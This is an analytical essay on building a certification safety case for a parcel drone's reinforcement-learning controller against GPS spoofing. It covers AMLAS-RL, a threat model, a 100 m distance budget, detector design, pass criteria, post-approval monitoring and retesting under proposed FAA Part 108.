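A safety case starts with a claim about the whole aircraft. Engineers break it into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one, and they write down what each claim assumes. For example, they might replace "the drone lands safely without GPS", which is too vague to test, with "in winds up to 12 m/s, the drone lands within 15 m of where it stopped using GPS", which they can check with test flights. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim despite its evidence. If every test landing took place in daylight over short grass, for example, the claim might fail at dusk over water. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters.

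AMLAS guides developers through a safety case for a component trained by supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. In its six stages, developers define what the component must do for safety, turn this into requirements for the policy, plan the training and testing, train the policy, have it verified, and integrate it into the vehicle. The planning stage differs most from AMLAS. Developers write a training plan and an internal test plan instead of producing data sets, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see.

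Imrie and colleagues' example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and appeared to meet the other two requirements. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the team advised returning to the planning stage.

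Starting near an obstacle was a good idea, but the trials establish neither the pass nor the failure on the first requirement. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%, and 57.6% in 250 trials with one between about 51% and 64%. The developers also compared the average time in unsafe zones, 16 steps, with a limit of 20 that applies to every mission, so many missions could have exceeded the limit. The printed formulas swap the codes for arrival and collision, so a vehicle that crashed in 60% of missions would satisfy the first formula. The parcel drone's criteria should state a confidence level where they rely on sampling, and should use the same quantity as the requirement.

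AMLAS-RL takes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle as given, and its example vehicle has accurate sensors and faces no attacker. The evidence package for the parcel drone therefore has to start by defining the hazard, the threat model and the requirement.

### Hazard, threat model and requirement

The hazard is that false GPS signals lead the drone away from its planned path while its position estimate shows nothing wrong. The operator assessed the risk on the ground by counting the people in a strip along that path. If the strip extends 100 m to each side of the 8 km route, it covers 1.6 square kilometres and contains about 3,200 people at the suburban density. Once the drone leaves the strip, the population figure and the checks for motorways and airfields no longer apply.

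The threat model could be as simple as the constant offset in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*. A certifier should assume a more capable attacker, because a manufacturer cannot control what people learn about its drone. In this safety case, the attacker:

- can capture the GPS receiver without causing a sudden jump
- knows the route, the drone's true position and the estimator's settings
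- has a copy of the policy
- can start at any moment and vary the false position freely

The attacker cannot change the drone's software or falsify readings from its other sensors. Jamming makes the drone land without GPS, as a spoofing alarm does.

Under this attack, the drone must stay within 100 m horizontally of its planned path until it is on the ground.

### The distance budget

The 100 m is a budget, which the engineers divide among everything that can carry the drone sideways:

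distance from path ≤ undetected drift + drift while landing without GPS + control error

In the idealised estimator, a cumulative test over the whole 20-minute flight limits undetected drift to about 77 m. The package allows another 15 m for landing without GPS and 5 m for control error, which is how far gusts and imperfect control push the drone from its intended position. The total is about 97 m, just within the budget. Drift along a straight path doesn't count towards this total, because it makes the drone early or late but doesn't take it off the path.

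Staying within the 15 m allowed for landing is hard because the drone's average drift over the ground must stay below about 0.45 m/s during the 33-second descent from 100 m, even in wind. The package therefore adds a downward-facing camera to measure this drift.

The remaining 3 m is also too little for the parcel drone's usual way of avoiding traffic, a 10 m sidestep, which would bring the total to 107 m. The policy would have to brake or change height instead.

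A test with a shorter memory breaks the budget. If it adds up only the last 60 seconds of innovations, or 300 readings, a spoofer can move the estimate about 17 m in each minute without an alarm. That is 0.29 m/s, or some 346 m over the flight. For a flight of T seconds and a memory of W seconds, the limit in metres is

undetected drift = T × √(5 / W)

Subtracting landing drift and control error leaves 80 m of the budget for undetected drift. To keep undetected drift within that limit on a 20-minute flight, the test needs a memory of at least 1,125 seconds, almost the entire flight.

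### Why sensor biases defeat a long memory

The sum of K times each innovation over a flight is the total distance that GPS has moved the estimate from where the inertial sensors alone would have placed it. A test with a 20-minute memory therefore raises an alarm unless GPS and the inertial sensors agree to within 77 m after 20 minutes.

Cheap inertial sensors cannot keep the position error below 77 m for 20 minutes on their own. A constant accelerometer error, or bias, of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 10 m after 20 seconds and about 36 km after 20 minutes. Staying below 77 m would take an accelerometer with a bias nearly 500 times smaller. Many estimators reduce the problem by estimating the bias and subtracting it, but that estimate depends largely on GPS, so a spoofer who alters the GPS signal slowly can corrupt it.

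Suppose that after this correction the predicted position still drifts by 0.1 m/s. Genuine GPS readings then lie 0.2 m to one side of the prediction on average, and the long test raises an alarm after about 500 seconds of normal flight. The 60-second test usually raises no alarm, because the bias adds only 60 m to a sum whose alarm limit is 173 m. An engineer could raise the long test's limit to tolerate the bias, but this would give the spoofer at least another 120 m.

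Persistent errors from reflections add up in the same way. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) simulates such errors for a different kind of detector and uses windows of 10 and 30 seconds. In the idealised estimator, a 30-second memory would allow about 490 m of drift over the flight.

### How an independent position reference changes the sum

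The drone can keep the short memory if a non-satellite reference regularly corrects its position. The drone could match camera images of the ground to a stored map, or the operator could install radio beacons at surveyed points. Suppose such a reference gives the position to within 3 m once a minute, and the drone restarts the test each time.

| Part of the budget, in metres | Whole-flight memory | 60-second memory | 60-second memory and a reference every minute |
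|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected drift | 77 | 346 | 17 |
| Error of the reference | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Landing without GPS | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Control error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sidestepping traffic | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 97 | 366 | 90 |

The reference allows the drone to sidestep other drones again. The drone's position estimate can now be wrong by up to 20 m, and control error adds up to 5 m, so the old 30 m separation rule could leave a true gap of only 5 m. The package raises the required separation to 50 m, which leaves at least 25 m if the other drone reports its position correctly. A drone following the new rule may have to move up to 50 m sideways.

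If the reference does not arrive, the drone will take about 35 seconds to drift the remaining 10 m. It can try again during that time, and must then land.

If the drone used one camera for both the position reference and the landing, fog or darkness could disable both. The manufacturer would have to restrict flights to conditions in which the camera works, or use beacons for the position reference.

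### Claims, evidence and pass criteria

The budget turns one broad claim into eight that somebody can check:

| Claim | Evidence | Pass criterion | Existing rule that could require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spoofer can move the estimate at most 17 m between references | Estimator analysis | The limit holds for the real estimator with the worst sensor biases found in production | FAA special-class security assessment; EASA's AMC 20-42, in practice at SAIL V or VI |
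| The policy stays within its 50 m allowance | Policy verification | Proof that no input produces an outward command once the estimated offset reaches 45 m | None explicitly, though EASA can ask at SAIL IV |
| No false signal defeats the whole system | Adversarial simulation | Two search methods each find ten planted faults, then neither finds a breach of 100 m in 100,000 flights | AMC 20-42, in practice at SAIL V or VI |
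| The detector rarely interrupts a normal flight | Detector false-alarm rate | No false alarm in 3,000 flights | FAA durability and reliability tests, indirectly |
| The real drone responds as the simulated one does | Hardware spoofing trials | In 30 trials, no breach, and a true position always within 5 m of the prediction | None |
| The drone lands within 15 m without GPS | Fallback flights | 299 successful landings in a row, including at the wind limit | FAA criterion on probable failures |
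| The assumptions remain true in service | Monitoring after approval | Position error below 20 m at every depot landing, or an explanation from stored raw data | None in force for this check |
| A retrained policy still meets the requirement | Retesting | The new policy passes the proof, a fresh search and a sample of hardware trials | None for spoofing, though the FAA's criteria require control of software changes |

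The estimator analysis has to cover the software's special cases as well as its equations. PX4's position reset, for example, would break the 17 m limit immediately. To establish that limit, the manufacturer needs a bound derived from what the detector allows. Panda's error bound is not enough by itself, because it starts from the largest offset the spoofer adds. With the idealised estimator's K of 0.1 and no other errors, Panda's bound on the position error equals that offset.

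The policy proof deliberately concerns the estimated offset, which on a straight leg can be calculated from the displacement to the goal. A proof that covers every input holds however large the GPS error is, and the budget adds that error separately. The 5 m between the 45 m threshold and the 50 m allowance gives the drone room to stop moving sideways. If the proof fails, a few lines of conventional code could cancel outward commands at 45 m, and a certifier might well prefer that code.

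Neither the proof nor the code shows that the policy avoids traffic sensibly when its position is wrong by up to 20 m. Panda measured his policy's sensitivity only for errors up to 40 cm, a fiftieth of that. Simulation has to cover the rest, and its findings depend on the search method. Panda scored three search methods on how well they mapped the trade-off between harm and ease of detection, and the scores ranged from about 0.75 to about 0.9. The criterion therefore requires two methods and uses planted faults to show that each can find faults.

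If the detector raises no alarms in 3,000 normal flights, totaling 1,000 hours, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that false alarms affect fewer than one flight in 1,000. The FAA's durability and reliability tests could reveal a poor detector indirectly, because they count an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area as a failure.

The fallback landings take much less time to test. By the same rule, 299 successful landings in a row show that the drone misses the 15 m circle in fewer than about 1% of landings, and the descents take less than three hours in total. Each test should start at cruising speed with an unexpected alarm, since landing from a calm hover would be easier than a real fallback landing. The FAA already lists GPS among the probable failures applicants must test, so this item needs the smallest change to current practice.

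Most of the 30 hardware spoofing trials could use a cabled signal simulator or a shielded chamber, with a few flights on an authorised range. The engineers should record the simulation's prediction before each trial. The 5 m tolerance is half of the margin left in the budget, so a larger gap between prediction and result would cast doubt on the budget.

### Monitoring after approval

The operator knows exactly where the depot's landing pad is, so it can check the position estimate on every return flight. An error above 20 m would mean that the drift limit or the reference had failed. After an emergency landing, the crew can do the same check by comparing the drone's true position with the planned path.

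Proposed Part 108 would require operators to report some cybersecurity incidents, but probably not the most useful kind, in which a drone detects spoofing and lands as designed. A record of that event could be used to warn every other operator nearby. According to Crowell & Moring, operators would have to report an incident if it led to loss of control of the aircraft or to unauthorised access to aircraft, premises, networks or data. They would have 96 hours from the incident, not from its discovery, but might take weeks to recognise a spoofed flight. Manufacturers would have 10 days to report an identified "hazard", a word that the proposal does not define.

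The proposal also includes conformance monitoring, according to Pilot Institute, a drone training company. If the monitor compares the planned path with the position the drone reports, a drone with spoofed GPS will appear to be on its planned path even when it is off course.

AMLAS-RL calls for a log of erroneous behaviour, and Imrie and colleagues recommend recording sequences of states, not just single outputs. The parcel drone's log should include policy inputs and commands as well as the raw satellite measurements and innovations. Engineers could then replay a suspicious flight through the estimator and the policy to find where the error began.

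### Retesting after retraining

If the manufacturer retrains the policy to keep 50 m from other drones instead of 30 m, it must repeat the policy proof and the adversarial search in full. The estimator analysis and the fallback landings remain valid because neither involves the policy. The manufacturer needs to check the false-alarm record, since sharper manoeuvres could increase the innovations. It should also repeat the few hardware trials in which the old and new policies' predicted commands differ most.

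The old attacks are a poor test of the new policy if developers used them in training. Imrie and colleagues separate the verification team from the developers, so that team can search for new attacks and withhold the results until the developers have frozen the policy. If the developers then train on those results too, the verification team has to search again.

The rule should be that the new policy must never breach the 100 m limit in the tests, and that the manufacturer must explain every encounter that the new policy handles worse than the old one did. Requiring the new policy to succeed everywhere the old one did would be too strict, because it could block a much safer policy over one strange encounter. Converting the parameters to another number format counts as retraining for this purpose.

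Changing the estimator's settings does not affect the policy proof, but it invalidates almost everything that depends on the 17 m limit. A new GPS receiver may produce different errors, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the hardware trials and measure the false-alarm rate again.

### Remaining doubt

A certifier would still have several doubts about a drone that passed every test. One is that the budget depends heavily on an innovation standard deviation of 2 m. If tall buildings raised that figure to 4 m and the engineers loosened the test to match, undetected drift would double to about 35 m per minute, and the budget's total would rise to 108 m. The operator would then need more frequent references, a wider strip or a different route.

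The threat model also assumes that the other sensors give correct readings. Park and Yoo cite earlier research on spoofing inertial sensors, so this assumption may not hold against every attacker. The position reference is uncertain too, because the camera in their simulation lost track outside an area about 4 m across. A manufacturer would have to show that its own camera works along all 8 km, in every season the drone flies.

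The largest gap concerns crewed aircraft. The drone can stay within 100 m of its path and still meet a helicopter inside that strip, and a 25 m separation that might be acceptable between two small drones would be alarming between a drone and a helicopter. The parcel drone would need a sensor that detects aircraft directly, with its own claim and evidence, before anyone could call the whole operation safe. Ryan reports that GAO found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

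### Is this too much for a small drone?

Aerospace America reported that drone companies are already worried about the cost of the hardware requirements in the FAA's draft of Part 108. This package would add a camera or beacons, months of engineering and access to a test range. A company with two drones could not reasonably pay for all of it.

The manufacturer would do most of the work once for each model and could spread the cost over every drone it sells. Much of the safety case would also carry over to similar models. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) uses a shared argument for a family of small drones. A regulator could also help by publishing a standard threat model and set of false signals.

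An operator can also avoid some of the cost by making shorter flights. With a 60-second memory and no position reference, undetected drift takes about 277 seconds to use up the available 80 m. A drone that finished its flight in four and a half minutes would stay within the 80 m if it avoided traffic by braking or changing height. The climb, drop and landing would take two minutes of that, leaving enough time to serve customers just over 1 km from the depot. The drone would still need the camera for landing.

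Over farmland, a regulator could reasonably drop the policy proof and accept a wider strip. Over a suburb, the drone's small size is a weaker reason to accept less evidence, because a few kilograms falling from 100 m can kill. Proposed Part 108 would also cover some aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), according to the FAA's fact sheet, so any standard written for it will have to require more evidence where the risk is higher. The drift limit, the fallback landings and at least some hardware spoofing trials seem a fair minimum for the parcel drone's 8 km route.

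### Can a fixed threat model last?

Attack methods change faster than certification standards. Park and Yoo published their attack on whole groups of drones in August 2026, so a certificate that listed the attacks known in July would have been out of date a month later. By November, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* had described a detector for such attacks that uses raw satellite measurements. The detector relies on a ground transmitter being much closer to the drones than a satellite is. Doubling the transmitter's distance cuts the strength of the evidence to a quarter, so an attacker can respond by moving further away. The paper also tests an attacker who adapts to the detector.

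The distance budget is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not rely on a list of attacks. The 17 m limit covers every sequence of false positions that reaches the estimator through GPS and passes the cumulative test, including sequences not yet invented. A new attack invalidates the argument only if it violates a stated assumption, for example by deceiving the camera as well. The adversarial search and the hardware trials depend on particular signals, so they will become outdated sooner than the estimator analysis.

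The safety case should therefore name the events that require it to be reviewed, such as a published attack on the position reference or an unexplained error at the depot. It should also have a fixed review date, because an attack may go unnoticed. Proposed Part 108 would make operators review their cybersecurity policies at least once a year, according to Crowell & Moring, but those policies must cover computer systems, employee access and the response to attacks. The FAA could add the drone's GPS threat model to that annual review and require the manufacturer to repeat any test whose assumptions had changed.
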